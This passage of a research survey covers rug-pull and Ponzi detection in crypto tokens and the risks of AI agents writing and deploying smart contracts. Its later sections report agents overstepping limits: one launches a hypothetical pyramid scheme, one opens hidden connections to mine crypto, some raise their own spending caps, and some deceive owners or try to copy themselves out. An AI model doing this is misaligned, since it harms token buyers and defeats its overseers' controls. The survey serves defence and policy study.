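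The price has now risen from 0.00001 to 0.00009 ETH per token, and a wallet that used this price would value the buyers' tokens at 60 ETH. But the pool holds only 30 ETH. If all the buyers sold, they would get back only the 20 ETH they had paid, and those who sold first would profit at the expense of the rest. The creator then withdraws the 30 ETH and the leftover tokens, gaining 20 ETH minus transaction fees. This leaves the buyers with 666,667 tokens and no market to sell them in.

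Anyone could have looked up who owned the pool's reserves and who was trading, but reading the code or simulating a sale would not have given any warning. Researchers therefore tried to predict rug pulls mainly from trading data, and later combined that data with a closer analysis of the code.

### Predicting a collapse from the trades

Mazorra, Adan and Daza (2022), in *Do Not Rug on Me*, set out to recognise rug pulls before they happened. They collected the tokens that people had listed on Uniswap V2, the second version of the exchange, up to 3 September 2021. They labelled a token malicious if it had been inactive for more than a month and its price or liquidity (the money in its pool) had collapsed without recovering. They measured a collapse and a recovery as follows:

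drop = (highest value − lowest later value) / highest value

recovery = (final value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

In the example, the pool's liquidity falls from 30 ETH to nothing and stays there, so the drop is 1 and the recovery is 0. Mazorra and colleagues found 26,957 malicious tokens and compared them with 631 tokens from projects that outside firms had audited. They concede that blockchain data can't separate a scam from a failed or abandoned project, although they think the two usually coincide.

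The model, a set of decision trees, used 16 features, such as the number of transactions and how concentrated token ownership was. The measure of concentration was the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all the owners' shares. It is 1 if one account owns everything and 0.1 if ten accounts own equal amounts.

In one experiment, the team tested each malicious token at a random moment before its collapse and each non-malicious token at five moments in its life. The model reached 99.4% accuracy, with 98.4% precision and 95.4% recall for recognising non-malicious tokens, whereas these two scores are usually reported for the malicious ones. Non-malicious tokens tended to be much larger and live longer, so the paper warns that the model may have learned to tell large tokens from small ones.

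A harder experiment tested all tokens at the same age. One hour after the pool opened, accuracy was still 99.0%, but a program that labeled every token malicious would have scored 97.7%. The table converts the published scores into approximate numbers of tokens, assuming the test covered all the tokens.

| | Model says non-malicious | Model says malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-malicious tokens | 451 | 180 | 631 |
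| Malicious tokens | 106 | 26,851 | 26,957 |

The model detects scams with 99.3% precision and 99.6% recall, but it also flags 180 of the 631 non-malicious tokens, a false-positive rate of 29%. Precision is high only because so few of the tokens are non-malicious. If half of the tokens were non-malicious and the error rates stayed the same, about 22% of the flagged tokens would be false positives.

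After 24 hours, the false-positive rate had fallen to 21%. But 93% of the rug pulls happened within a day of the pool's creation, so the later tests probably included many tokens that had already collapsed.

### Locked liquidity

People who supply a pool's reserves receive LP tokens, which the holder can redeem for a share of those reserves. To reassure buyers, a creator can destroy the LP tokens or lock them in a contract until a set date. Unicrypt was the most popular locking service when Mazorra and colleagues wrote their paper. They report that 90% of tokens with such locks eventually became rug pulls or malicious tokens.

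The 90% figure for tokens that used Unicrypt combines labels with model predictions. Of the 745 labelled tokens, 725 (97.3%) were malicious. The model predicted that 2,211 of the 2,544 unlabelled tokens (86.9%) were malicious too. Combined, that is 2,936 of 3,289 tokens, or 89%.

Among all the labelled tokens, locked or not, 97.7% were malicious, nearly the same share as among locked tokens. Both percentages also depend on how the team built its dataset, since only audited tokens could count as non-malicious. The figures don't show that locks attract fraud, but they give buyers little reason to trust a token because it has a lock.

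A lock offers little protection because it only stops the creator from withdrawing the reserves. Mazorra and colleagues also describe "sell" rug pulls, in which the creator keeps a large stock of tokens outside the pool and sells them after others have bought. In the example, a creator with another 9,000,000 tokens could sell them for about 28.9 of the pool's 30 ETH, even if the reserves were locked. Other creators rely on special powers in the token's code.

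*RPHunter* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a token called ZHONGHUA whose creator had locked the initial liquidity. The price rose to 6.5 times its starting value. The creator then used a hidden privilege in the code to sell 990 billion tokens for 5.884 ETH, and the price fell by a factor of 4,000.

### RPHunter's two graphs

The ZHONGHUA fraud left evidence in both the code and the trades, and the detector RPHunter uses both. Its developers collected 1,048 reported rug pulls on Ethereum and similar blockchains from five security platforms. They dropped 131 tokens without source code and 272 without transactions, which left 645. Three experts independently read each contract, located the transaction that set off the price collapse and examined the trades before it. They then settled disagreements by discussion and a vote.

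The experts found that, of the 645 contracts, 203 had code that restricted sales, 144 had code that let the owner change settings such as trading fees, and 189 had code that altered balances. Some contracts had more than one of these. But 229, more than a third, had no obvious risk in the code. Most of their creators had withdrawn reserves that they hadn't locked.

RPHunter represents a token as two graphs. To build the code graph, it decompiles the bytecode into short sequences of instructions called blocks. Each block is a node, and arrows show which block can run next and where data moves. RPHunter then applies rules for eight known code risks and marks the blocks and arrows involved as critical. For example, one rule detects a transfer function that depends on a list only the owner can change.

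In the token-flow graph, each node is an account and each arrow is a transfer between accounts. RPHunter uses only a token's first 500 transactions. It describes each account by 14 numbers, including whether the account created the token and how central it is in the network, and each transfer by another 14, such as its size and the time since the contract's deployment. Accounts in the rug pulls scored six times higher on two measures of centrality than accounts in normal tokens, because a few accounts dominated the trading.

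A graph neural network then summarises each graph. It updates the numbers for every node by mixing in those of its neighbours, repeats this once, and averages the results over the whole graph. RPHunter reduces each summary to eight numbers so that the two graphs count equally at the start. An attention module then calculates how much weight to give each graph for the token. The last layer uses the weighted numbers to classify the token as a rug pull or benign.

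Wu and colleagues tested RPHunter on the 645 rug pulls and 1,675 benign tokens from an existing dataset. It reached 95.3% precision and 93.8% recall, with a false-positive rate of 1.8%. Its F1 score was 94.5%, compared with 76.2% for the commercial service GoPlus and 75.5% for the team's reconstruction of Mazorra and colleagues' model.

### What the trades add to the code

The team also tested each graph alone and varied the amount of trading history.

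| Evidence | Transactions used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | None | 92.7% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| Trades only | 100 | 63.6% | 66.1% | 64.8% |
| Trades only | 500 | 71.7% | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Both | 100 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 91.8% |
| Both | 500 | 95.3% | 93.8% | 94.5% |

Most of RPHunter's performance comes from the contract code. Adding trading data raises the F1 score by only one percentage point after 100 transactions and by less than four after 500. This low dependence on trading history is the main reason the combined system works almost as well with little history as with more, a result Wu and colleagues emphasise.

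Trades are weak evidence partly because a token's organisers can generate them, as VAULT's creator did. *A Midsummer Meme's Dream*, a study of 34,988 meme coins on four blockchains, found signs of artificial growth in 82.89% of the coins that gained more than 100%.

The code graph's high recall is harder to explain. Because 229 rug pulls showed no obvious code risk, a detector that found only obvious risks could reach a recall of at most 64%. The code graph reached 89%, so it must have caught at least two thirds of those 229. Wu and colleagues think these contracts differ subtly in structure from normal ones.

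But those differences might have nothing to do with fraud. The benign tokens came from a separate dataset built for research on Ethereum, while the rug pulls came from several blockchains, so the network may have partly learned to tell the two datasets apart. Any copies of the same contract in both the training and test data would also improve its test results, as they did in the Ponzi studies.

It is also uncertain how early RPHunter's warnings come, because its cut-off is a number of transactions, not the time of the collapse. About 16% of the rug pulls had no more than 100 transactions in total, so for those tokens even the shortest version could have included the creator's withdrawal. *TMRugPull* (2026) identifies the same problem in many public datasets, which contain signs of the collapse itself, so detectors trained on them score better than they would in real use.

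### RPHunter on a month of new tokens

Wu and colleagues then ran the detector on 9,528 tokens deployed on Ethereum between 1 and 29 May 2024. It flagged 4,801, just over half. They checked a random sample of 247 flagged tokens with published source code and found 23 false alarms, a precision of 90.7%.

This precision is close to the score on the test set, but the false-positive rate is much worse. If 9.3% of all the alarms were wrong, RPHunter flagged about 447 legitimate tokens. It didn't flag 4,727 tokens, so at most that many more were legitimate. The false-positive rate was therefore at least 8.6%, nearly five times the 1.8% on the test set. Precision stayed similar because rug pulls were more common among the new tokens than in the test data.

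Nobody checked the tokens that RPHunter did not flag, so its recall is unknown. The reviewers also looked for the same code risks that RPHunter's rules cover, so their check was not fully independent.

RPHunter takes about 21 seconds per token, but it may not have long to gather transactions. The rug pull of MNHA, one of the tokens it flagged, was over eight minutes after deployment. The token's creator blocked sales for part of that time, as in a honeypot token, and then emptied the pool.

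### Creators who repeat the fraud

Since a new token has little history, its creator's history may be more useful. *Token Spammers, Rug Pulls, and SniperBots* (Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues, 2022) examined about 1.4 million tokens that appeared on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain up to March 2022. About 60% were active for less than a day. Of the addresses that created tokens, 1% created between 20% and 25% of all the tokens.

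The busiest address created 17,936 tokens but used only 76 different names. One token was called OnlyFans, after the website. On 7 June 2021, the creator put it into a pool with about $7,180 worth of BNB, the blockchain's currency. The first buyer arrived six seconds later, and about a dozen addresses spent a total of $958 on the token. Two hours after creating it, the creator withdrew everything from the pool, making a profit of $958 minus fees.

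Cernera and colleagues searched the pools of all tokens that had lasted less than a day for the same pattern, a single deposit and a single withdrawal of at least 99% of it. They found 266,340 such pools on BNB Smart Chain (64% of those they examined) and 21,594 on Ethereum (81%).

Most of these attempts earned little or nothing. The creator profited in 39% of cases on BNB Smart Chain and 62% on Ethereum. But an attempt cost about $10 on average on BNB Smart Chain, compared with $400 on Ethereum, so one success could pay for many failures. One address made 16,102 attempts.

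Many of the buyers were programs too. Sniper bots automatically buy new tokens, often within seconds of the pool's opening, and try to resell them at a higher price. Websites and advertisements don't influence these purchases. On BNB Smart Chain, 130 addresses that behaved like sniper bots had traded in more than 85% of the rug-pull pools.

Cernera and colleagues suggest that exchanges flag tokens from serial creators and from new addresses linked to them. This would probably work better on BNB Smart Chain, where 75% of serial creators had carried out at least one apparent rug pull, than on Ethereum, where fewer than 8% had. A warning based only on how many tokens someone has created would mostly be wrong on Ethereum.

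### How many tokens are rug pulls?

Published estimates of rug pulls range from under 4% of new tokens to almost all of them. The low figure comes from Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025). It counted 2,063,519 tokens launched in 2024, of which 873,957 reached an exchange with liquidity pools. It classified 74,037 as suspected pump-and-dumps, which by its definition can end in a rug pull. That is 3.59% of all tokens launched and 8.5% of those that reached such an exchange.

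Chainalysis counted a token as suspect if a liquidity provider had withdrawn at least 65% of the liquidity in its pool, worth $1,000 or more. The pool also had to have more than 100 transactions and to have since become inactive. In 94% of the suspected pools, the address that created the pool also drained it. Chainalysis cautions that its methods detect patterns of behaviour, not intent.

Small changes in method greatly change the share of tokens flagged. A year earlier, Chainalysis had found that more than half of the Ethereum tokens listed on exchanges in 2023 met its criteria, according to Blockworks' *Average potential crypto rug pull makes $2,600 in profit*. That count excluded tokens that never reached an exchange, and it required only five purchases by unconnected traders instead of 100 transactions.

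At the other extreme, CoinDesk (2025) reported a finding by the company Solidus Labs that 98.6% of tokens from Pump.fun, a launchpad on the Solana blockchain, were rug pulls or pump-and-dumps. Of the more than seven million tokens launched there since January 2024, only 97,000 had kept at least $1,000 in liquidity, and the 98.6% is the share that hadn't. According to the security company DeepStrike, the figure covers tokens with at least five trades and doesn't show that each low-liquidity token was an intentional fraud. It would also include a joke token that a few people bought and then forgot. Pump.fun disputed the findings.

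Solidus Labs also found signs of rug pulls in 93% of 388,000 pools on Raydium, a Solana exchange. The median amount was $2,832, according to The Defiant.

Chainalysis and Solidus Labs both sell products to detect this kind of activity, so they have a commercial interest in high numbers. Chainalysis makes software for tracing crypto payments, and the website for Solidus Labs' earlier study, *The Rug Pull Report*, promotes the company's tools to compliance teams. However, Chainalysis made its criteria stricter in 2025 and published a much lower number.

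An academic estimate falls between these extremes. In *From Hype to Collapse*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 100,063 tokens issued on three Solana exchanges in the first half of 2025. They labelled 76,469 as rug pulls, with losses of at least $151 million, or about $2,000 per token. A manual check of 382 random cases found one wrong label (0.26%).

| Source | Tokens or pools examined | Main criterion | Share |
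|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis | 2.06 million tokens, 2024 | Large withdrawal from a pool that is now inactive | 3.6% |
| Wu and colleagues | 9,528 Ethereum tokens, May 2024 | Flagged by RPHunter | 50% |
| Chen and colleagues | 100,063 Solana tokens, early 2025 | Trading matches known frauds | 76% |
| Solidus Labs | 388,000 Raydium pools | Signs of a rug pull | 93% |
| Solidus Labs | Over 7 million Pump.fun tokens | Less than $1,000 in liquidity | 98.6% |

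Chen and colleagues left out Pump.fun tokens that never got a liquidity pool. Including millions of these would have changed their percentage considerably, even though few people could have lost much money on them.

### When every token runs the same code

On Solana, RPHunter would lose its better source of evidence, the contract code. Ordinary Solana tokens all use a shared program, and their creators can't add rules of their own, so there is no separate contract to analyse. A creator can keep certain built-in powers, such as freezing a holder's account. A detector has to rely on those settings and on trading data.

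A detector also has little time. *Catching the Rug* (Li, 2026) collected 6.4 million Solana tokens over seven months and found that the vast majority showed signs of a rug pull within an hour of launch. Among the rug pulls that Chen and colleagues identified, the median time from a token's creation to the first fraudulent profit was 35.5 minutes.

*Early Rug Pull Detection on Solana* (Heydaridoost, Kashani and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a detector can perform under these conditions. The researchers started with 2,700 tokens and made predictions after 12.5, 35.5 and 93 minutes. They counted a token as a rug pull if its liquidity fell by more than 80% within a day of its creation and stayed low for the next half hour, and its price fell by more than 90%. The models used only data from before each prediction, and the researchers removed tokens that had already collapsed by then. They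 trained the models on older tokens and tested them on newer ones.

The scores were much lower than in the earlier studies. The team used average precision, which measures how well a model ranks rug pulls above other tokens. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the share of rug pulls in the data, which was 30% to 39% in the full samples. On tokens the team could observe at all three times, a decision-tree model similar to the one Mazorra and colleagues used scored 0.464 after 12.5 minutes and 0.393 after 93 minutes, so waiting longer didn't help.

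Graph neural networks didn't detect rug pulls earlier either. Transfers in rug pulls already looked different after 12.5 minutes, mainly because a few accounts received a larger share of them. But none of the three networks, given 12.5 minutes of data, did significantly better than the decision trees at any of the three times. Heydaridoost and colleagues call the result inconclusive because their test sets were too small to detect a difference in average precision of less than about 0.10.

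## AI agents that write and deploy contracts

Most of the frauds that researchers have used to test detectors date from before AI agents could build software unaided. By late 2026, an agent given a description of a program can write the code, run it and fix the errors, often finishing work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. A fraudulent contract can be a much smaller job. The 138 Ponzi contracts that Bartoletti and his colleagues first found by hand were all shorter than 120 lines.

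Agents are also skilled with smart contract code. In a project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested agents in simulation on contracts that real attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all since replaced by newer models, found ways to take a combined $4.6 million. Exploiting a contract is a different task from writing a fraudulent one, but both require understanding precisely how a contract moves money.

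In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) expect it to become normal for AI to write most of the code in smart contracts. Their June 2026 survey comes from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group across several universities.

### Giving an agent a wallet

To deploy a contract, an agent needs an account, some crypto for the fee and software that connects it to the blockchain. The crypto exchange Coinbase supplies the account and software through AgentKit, a toolkit that gives an agent a wallet and a set of ready-made actions. The documentation lists transfers, swaps and contract deployments among these actions, and the product page adds token launches. In *Introducing AgentKit*, Coinbase looked forward to agents that deploy and manage contracts "without human intervention".

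ElizaOS, an open-source framework, became popular in October 2024 through a trading agent built on it. *Paper Agents, Paper Gains* (Yu, Zhao and Sui, 2026) reports that the framework's core contains no trading functions, and that developers add them from a registry of more than 90 optional plug-ins. One ready-made ElizaOS agent, the "Token Launcher", deploys meme tokens, manages their liquidity and runs campaigns to promote them. Honest token launches and rug pulls both begin with these steps.

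According to *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), ElizaOS scores the risk of a proposed transaction from the token's performance and market conditions, and blocks the transaction if the score is too poor. These safety checks protect the agent's owner from a bad trade, but they don't protect people who buy a token the agent has launched.

Many projects described as AI agents do less than the name suggests. Of the ten that Yu and colleagues selected to represent the range of AI investment agents, only three actively traded with pooled funds. The ElizaOS team told the researchers that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The findings only run to November 2025, and models have improved since. Launching a token also takes much less judgement than trading profitably.

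Allen and colleagues warn against confusing automation with independence. A wallet lets an agent make payments without asking for approval each time, but the agent still runs on somebody's computer, and that person can switch it off.

### Why blockchains might make agents more dangerous

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that such access leads to kinds of harm that don't arise when agents use ordinary money. They begin with four properties of blockchains. Sovereignty means that no bank or government stands between payer and payee to halt a payment. Immutability means that nobody can reverse a transaction or, in most cases, change a contract. Pseudonymity means that accounts carry addresses instead of names. Transactions are also trustless, which means that the parties don't have to trust each other, because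 a contract pays automatically once someone has met its conditions.

In Marino and Juels's main example, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They use the example to illustrate three new kinds of harm.

| Kind of harm | Properties behind it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sovereignty, immutability | Nobody can remove the contract, and it may go on taking money after someone has shut down the agent |
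| Anonymity | Pseudonymity | Investigators may be unable to tell which agent launched the scheme, or how many others are doing the same |
| Automaticity | Trustless transactions | The agent uses the proceeds to fund a contract that automatically pays strangers for committing a crime |

Marino and Juels concede that reasonable people disagree with them. Some scholars think the four properties have important gaps. Exchanges can identify customers who convert crypto into ordinary money, issuers of dollar tokens can freeze those tokens, and the public record of payments can reveal people's identities. The Ethereum community has also reversed transactions at least once. Other critics consider the dangers of AI overblown, or expect developers to stop agents from acting against their owners' wishes.

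Critics might also object that these harms existed on blockchains before AI agents did. Marino and Juels reply that agents add new properties, including the ability to work at scale and a tendency to make mistakes or pursue the wrong goals. This answer is only partly convincing. Forsage's founders were human, and nobody could remove their contract either. Large-scale fraud doesn't require an agent. Years ago, a single address created 17,936 tokens, presumably with ordinary software. The most important difference is that an agent could commit fraud without any person having decided to do so.

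That is one of three ways an agent might deploy a harmful contract, and each needs a different remedy.

### A person orders the fraud

Someone can ask an agent to write a fraudulent contract. The agent then does the work of a hired programmer, and the person's intent is as clear as if they had written the code themselves.

AI agents probably change the economics of token fraud less than one might expect, because such fraud was already cheap. Cernera and colleagues put the average cost of an attempted rug pull on BNB Smart Chain at about $10, and most serial creators could reuse the same code. An agent mainly helps people who can't program or who want a contract for which no template exists.

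### The agent chooses fraud in pursuit of a goal

In Marino and Juels's example, the owner never mentions fraud, but the instruction sets no limits, so a pyramid scheme satisfies it. Developers can make the same mistake during training if they reward a result without excluding harmful ways of achieving it. Training can also leave an agent with goals that nobody intended, and such an agent may try to acquire money because it helps with almost any goal.

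Allen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an AI to write a program that makes money from a given smart contract. The agent has to decide for itself which boundaries to respect, if any.

There is still little evidence for this danger. Marino and Juels open their paper with three real incidents. One agent meant to tip somebody $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Another sent an attacker $100,000 after receiving a malicious command. In the third, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found that an agent had opened hidden network connections to mine crypto, although nobody had told it to. The mining case shows an agent seeking money on its own initiative, but none of the three involved a fraudulent contract, and the pyramid scheme is hypothetical.

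### The agent passes on harmful code unknowingly

An agent can also cause harm while carrying out a legitimate request. In November 2024, a man asked ChatGPT for a script to buy a token on Pump.fun. The script sent his wallet's private key, which gives full control over the money inside, to a scam website. Within 30 minutes of running it, he had lost about $2,500. Scammers had posted instructions for using their site on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other places that programmers trust and where AI companies are likely to collect training data.

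*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026) investigated how often this happens. The researchers started with two databases of known scam websites and found 28,570 pages that were still readable. For each page, a language model wrote programming requests that the page might seem to answer. Four models, sometimes including the one that had written the request, then wrote the code, and three security services checked every web address in it. Three of the researchers also read the requests that had led to malicious code, to check that an ordinary developer might plausibly have made them.

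The models wrote about a million programs, and on average 4.24% contained a malicious address. Every request began with a scam page, so this rate doesn't measure a typical programmer's risk.

The team then collected 1,377 requests to which all four models had responded with malicious code, and gave them to seven models released in 2025. The share of requests that produced malicious code ranged from 12.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 47.3% for DeepSeek's model. Chen and colleagues describe this as a stress test, because they had chosen requests on which earlier models failed. About a quarter of the requests named a scam site.

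General-purpose safety filters hardly helped. An Nvidia product detected at most 0.7% of the malicious code from any model, and OpenAI's moderation service flagged none of it. When the researchers let GPT-4o search the web and told it to check every address, its rate of malicious code fell from 50% to 29%. They recommend checking each address in the generated code against databases of known scams before showing the code to the user. None of the production models seemed to apply this simple check.

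The study covers web addresses, not the rules of smart contracts. But an agent that relies on a dishonest tutorial could plausibly deploy a contract that sends money to a stranger, and the agent's owner might be the first to lose money.

### What the public record shows

There appears to be no published count of fraudulent contracts written by AI. Such a count would be hard to make because the blockchain stores a contract's bytecode but not who or what wrote it. It also doesn't record whether software or a person started a transaction. Four of the ten projects that Yu and colleagues examined traded or advised from public addresses, but the researchers couldn't verify which had started any given transaction.

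Registers of agents don't solve the problem, partly because a fraudulent agent would have little reason to register. ERC-8004 is a standard under which agents can record an identity and collect ratings on a blockchain. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) counted more than 170,000 registrations between late January and mid-May 2026. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on the Base blockchain had a valid description and at least one working service. When the team removed feedback from reviewers who seemed to be working together, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid ratings left.

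Losses on AI-themed tokens can't replace a count of fraudulent contracts written by AI either. Yu and colleagues studied 11 agent projects whose token holders had collectively lost $191.7 million. They attribute the losses to an immature market that lets anyone launch an agent, however naive or speculative. People can lose money on an overpriced token without any fraud in its contract, and neither kind of loss shows that an AI wrote the code.

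Scammers appear to have used AI to advertise fraudulent contracts. In August 2025, SentinelLABS's *Smart Contract Scams* described a series of YouTube videos offering free trading bots. Viewers who followed the instructions deployed a contract themselves and paid ether into it, which the scammers then took. Several of the videos appeared to be AI-generated, with flat voices, lip movements that didn't match the sound, and narrators who never turned their heads.

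SentinelLABS found signs of AI only in the videos, not in the contracts. The most profitable video didn't look AI-generated. It had more than 387,000 views, and the scammers' address connected with it took in about $902,000, while the addresses behind two other scams received about $28,000 and $15,000. This shows that someone could run a profitable contract fraud in 2024 without obvious help from AI, but there are too few cases to show that human presenters are more persuasive.

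### Usage policies and refusals

The companies that run the models can act first. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use their models for fraud and can close the accounts of those who do. But a company has to notice the fraud before it can close an account, so much depends on whether the model refuses to help.

Marino and Juels call for developers to test how readily an agent creates scam contracts before giving it access to crypto. The benchmarks they cite measure other behavior, such as whether agents attack existing contracts or fall for fraud themselves. Good results on these benchmarks don't show how often a model would refuse to write a fraudulent contract.

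The refusal figures from Chen and colleagues don't show this either, since their requests looked like ordinary programming work. They do illustrate a drawback of strict filters. Gemini 2.5 Pro's content filter stopped 40% of the requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5, but the malicious shares of the programs the two models completed were almost the same, at 22% and 25%. Gemini was little better at avoiding scam sites and did better overall mainly because it wrote fewer programs.

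Refusals should work best when the fraud is in the code. A model that reads contracts well can recognise a payout rule that pays old investors with new deposits, but not a future rug pull, because the creator may ask for a normal token. If an agent comes up with the fraud itself, there is no suspicious request to refuse, so the model's training would have to keep it from acting on its own plan.

### Spending caps

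A wallet can restrict an agent's transactions regardless of how its model behaves. The payments company Circle offers wallets that let owners cap how much USDC an agent may move per transaction, day, week or month, and specify which addresses it may or may not deal with. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a longer list of controls, including time limits, restrictions on which assets the agent can use and a way to revoke its powers in an emergency. Allen and colleagues add circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically if it suddenly starts spending unusually fast.

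These controls are suited to preventing the accidents that Marino and Juels describe. With a $1,000 limit, the agent that meant to tip $100 couldn't have sent $450,000. The controls are less suited to stopping fraud, because a cap limits what the agent spends, not what a contract receives. Forsage passed about $340 million from newcomers to earlier participants, and none of it had to come from the wallet that deployed the contract. Even a cap of a few hundred dollars would allow many deployments on a blockchain with low fees.

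A list of permitted actions would offer more protection. If a wallet can pay approved suppliers but can't deploy contracts or launch tokens, the agent has to ask its owner before doing either. The agent must also be unable to change these limits. *I-HITL* (2026), a paper by researchers from Cornell Tech and Yale, found that agents could sometimes raise their own spending caps.

### Human approval for deployments

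Some wallets require signatures from several parties before they send a transaction, and Marino and Juels suggest that one of these parties be a human or a more trusted agent. Most agents would rarely need to deploy a contract, so requiring this signature for each deployment would be a small burden. Requiring it for every payment would defeat the purpose of an agent that makes thousands of small ones.

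Whether human approval would prevent fraud depends on who signs. A person who ordered the fraud will approve it. An honest owner whose agent proposes a pyramid scheme can refuse, if they understand the contract. A professional research engineer needed several weeks to work out Forsage's rules from its published code, and few owners will make that effort. Marino and Juels also worry about agents that deceive people into approving a transaction without really checking it.

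A plain-language summary of the contract would help, but the agent that wrote the contract shouldn't also write the summary. A separate model could describe who pays whom and flag any special powers the creator keeps. It would miss some problems, as TrapHunter does, but the owner would at least have a specific question to ask before signing.

The signature could also help prosecutors prove intent. If the owner approved the contract after reading a warning about its payout rule, that approval would be much better evidence than a bare instruction to make money.

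### Kill switches

An agent's operator can usually shut it down, and so can the company that hosts it or provides the model. But this kind of kill switch stops only the agent, so any contract it has already deployed will keep running.

Agents could also become harder to shut down. Some projects run them on decentralised networks instead of one company's servers. Allen and colleagues coin the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can turn off, whether by design or because they have escaped and copied themselves. They cite studies in which models could do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside servers but could not complete the whole process, partly because hosting companies asked them to verify their identity.

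A contract can be stopped only if someone built an off switch into it before deployment. Marino and Juels propose research on such switches for contracts that agents deploy. In Forsage's case, a switch could have ended new payments on the day of the first official warning, if someone willing to use it had held the key.

Deciding who holds the key is the hard part. If the agent's owner holds it, a fraudulent owner won't use it, or will use it to trap buyers, as the creators of some honeypot tokens do. An independent key holder, such as an auditor, would be safer, but it would have power over other people's money and become a target for thieves. Many blockchain users would object that such a switch gives one party the control that blockchains were meant to avoid. Marino and Juels accept that the community will support controls like these only if they are restricted to agents, but pseudonymity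 makes it difficult to tell which contracts belong to agents.

### Developer liability

Existing financial rules apply mainly to people who run a service. Since 2013, the US Treasury's financial crime unit has regulated businesses that exchange or administer crypto as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. Allen and colleagues explain that the US prosecution over Tornado Cash, a service that conceals where crypto came from, was based more on running the service than on writing its unchangeable contracts. If an agent funds, deploys and runs a service for someone else, it isn't obvious who the operator is.

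The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in the US Congress, would make AI developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill was still a discussion draft at the time, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The word "unintended" seems to fit an agent that commits fraud on its own initiative better than one that follows a criminal's order. It could also cover harmful code that a model passes on without detecting the harm, depending on the final wording and on what counts as the model's action. A developer that expects to pay for such damage has a reason to test for the behavior that causes it before release.

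But victims would first have to find out which model was involved. The blockchain doesn't record this, so they would need the agent's logs or its owner's cooperation. They would also have to have lost enough to justify a lawsuit, and the buyers of VAULT, for example, had not.

### What changes with open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can run a copy on their own computer. Some of these models can now program well, including some of the smaller ones. At ICML, Chen and colleagues reported that three versions of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, the smallest of which fits on a good laptop, produced malicious code for 35% to 42% of the stress-test requests.

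| Limit | With an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Usage policy | The licence may forbid fraud, but the developer can't see what people do with their copies or take them back |
| Refusals | Users can retrain the model until it refuses less |
| Checking generated code for scam addresses | Whoever runs the model decides whether to do it |
| Spending caps and human approval | Work as before, because they belong to the wallet |
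| Shutting down the agent | Only the operator or the hosting company can do it, not the model's developer |
| Kill switch in the contract | Works as before, if the contract has one |
| Developer liability | Harder to apply, because other people may have changed the model and its developer may be abroad |

Wallet controls are the most reliable limit, but only for people who choose to use them. The network will accept a deployment from any ordinary Ethereum account, without a cap or a second signature. A fraudster who runs an open-weight model with such an account avoids every limit in the table except, possibly, a hosting company's decision to shut the agent down. An honest owner has good reason to accept caps and approvals, since they also protect the owner's money. These controls are therefore more promising against an agent that goes wrong than against a person who wants to commit fraud.

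## How detectors do on contracts unlike those they learned from

An AI agent can write a new contract for every fraud, so a detector's scores on contracts like those it learned from may be a poor guide to how well it would detect these new ones. Most published scores come from a random split, in which researchers shuffle a set of labelled contracts, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. The test contracts are new to the detector, but they come from the same years as the training contracts and often from the same programmers.

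### Random splits and splits by date

Randomly splitting contracts into training and test sets overstates a detector's performance, partly because near-copies of a contract can end up in both sets, as in the Ponzi studies. A random split also lets the detector learn from contracts newer than the ones it is tested on, which *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls temporal bias.

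Suppose someone invents a trick in March and 39 other people copy it by December. If researchers put a random 80% of the year's contracts into the training set, the detector will on average learn from 32 of the 40 examples before it is tested on the other eight. A detector in use in March would have had no examples of the trick to learn from.

Splitting contracts by date avoids this problem. Researchers train the detector on older contracts and test it on newer ones, which shows how well it would have done if someone had started using it on a particular day. Heydaridoost and colleagues also left out the few Solana tokens, at most nine of 1,961, whose outcome was still unknown when the next group began. It takes about a day to find out whether a new token is a rug pull, so a model trained on Monday morning can't learn from the outcome of Sunday evening's tokens.

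Detectors can score lower on newer contracts even if fraudsters haven't invented anything. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026), a study of fraud detection on Bitcoin, notes that fraud data change when criminals react to detectors, when prices move, and when the police break up a group. Honest contracts and compilers change too. A detector can also score well on newer contracts without being able to catch new kinds of fraud, because many newer frauds are copies of old ones.

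### Ponzi detectors on newer schemes

To compare SourceP with older Ponzi detectors, Lu and colleagues trained on the oldest 5,990 contracts in their dataset, which included 250 Ponzi contracts, and tested on the newest 508, which included more than 60.

| Detector | What it uses | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Opcodes | 88% | 23% |
| SVM | Opcodes | 92% | 38% |
| Ridge classifier | Opcodes | 83% | 45% |
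| MulCas | Opcodes and facts about the developer | 95% | 67% |
| SourceP | Source code and data flow | 96% | 89% |

The three opcode classifiers were usually right when they flagged a contract, but they missed more than half of the newer Ponzi contracts. Lu and colleagues gave a random-split score only for SourceP, so we can't tell how much of the other detectors' weakness came from the age of their training data. SourceP had about the same F1 score on both splits, but it needed enough training examples. When its training data included only the 100 oldest Ponzi contracts, it found just 55% of the next 50.

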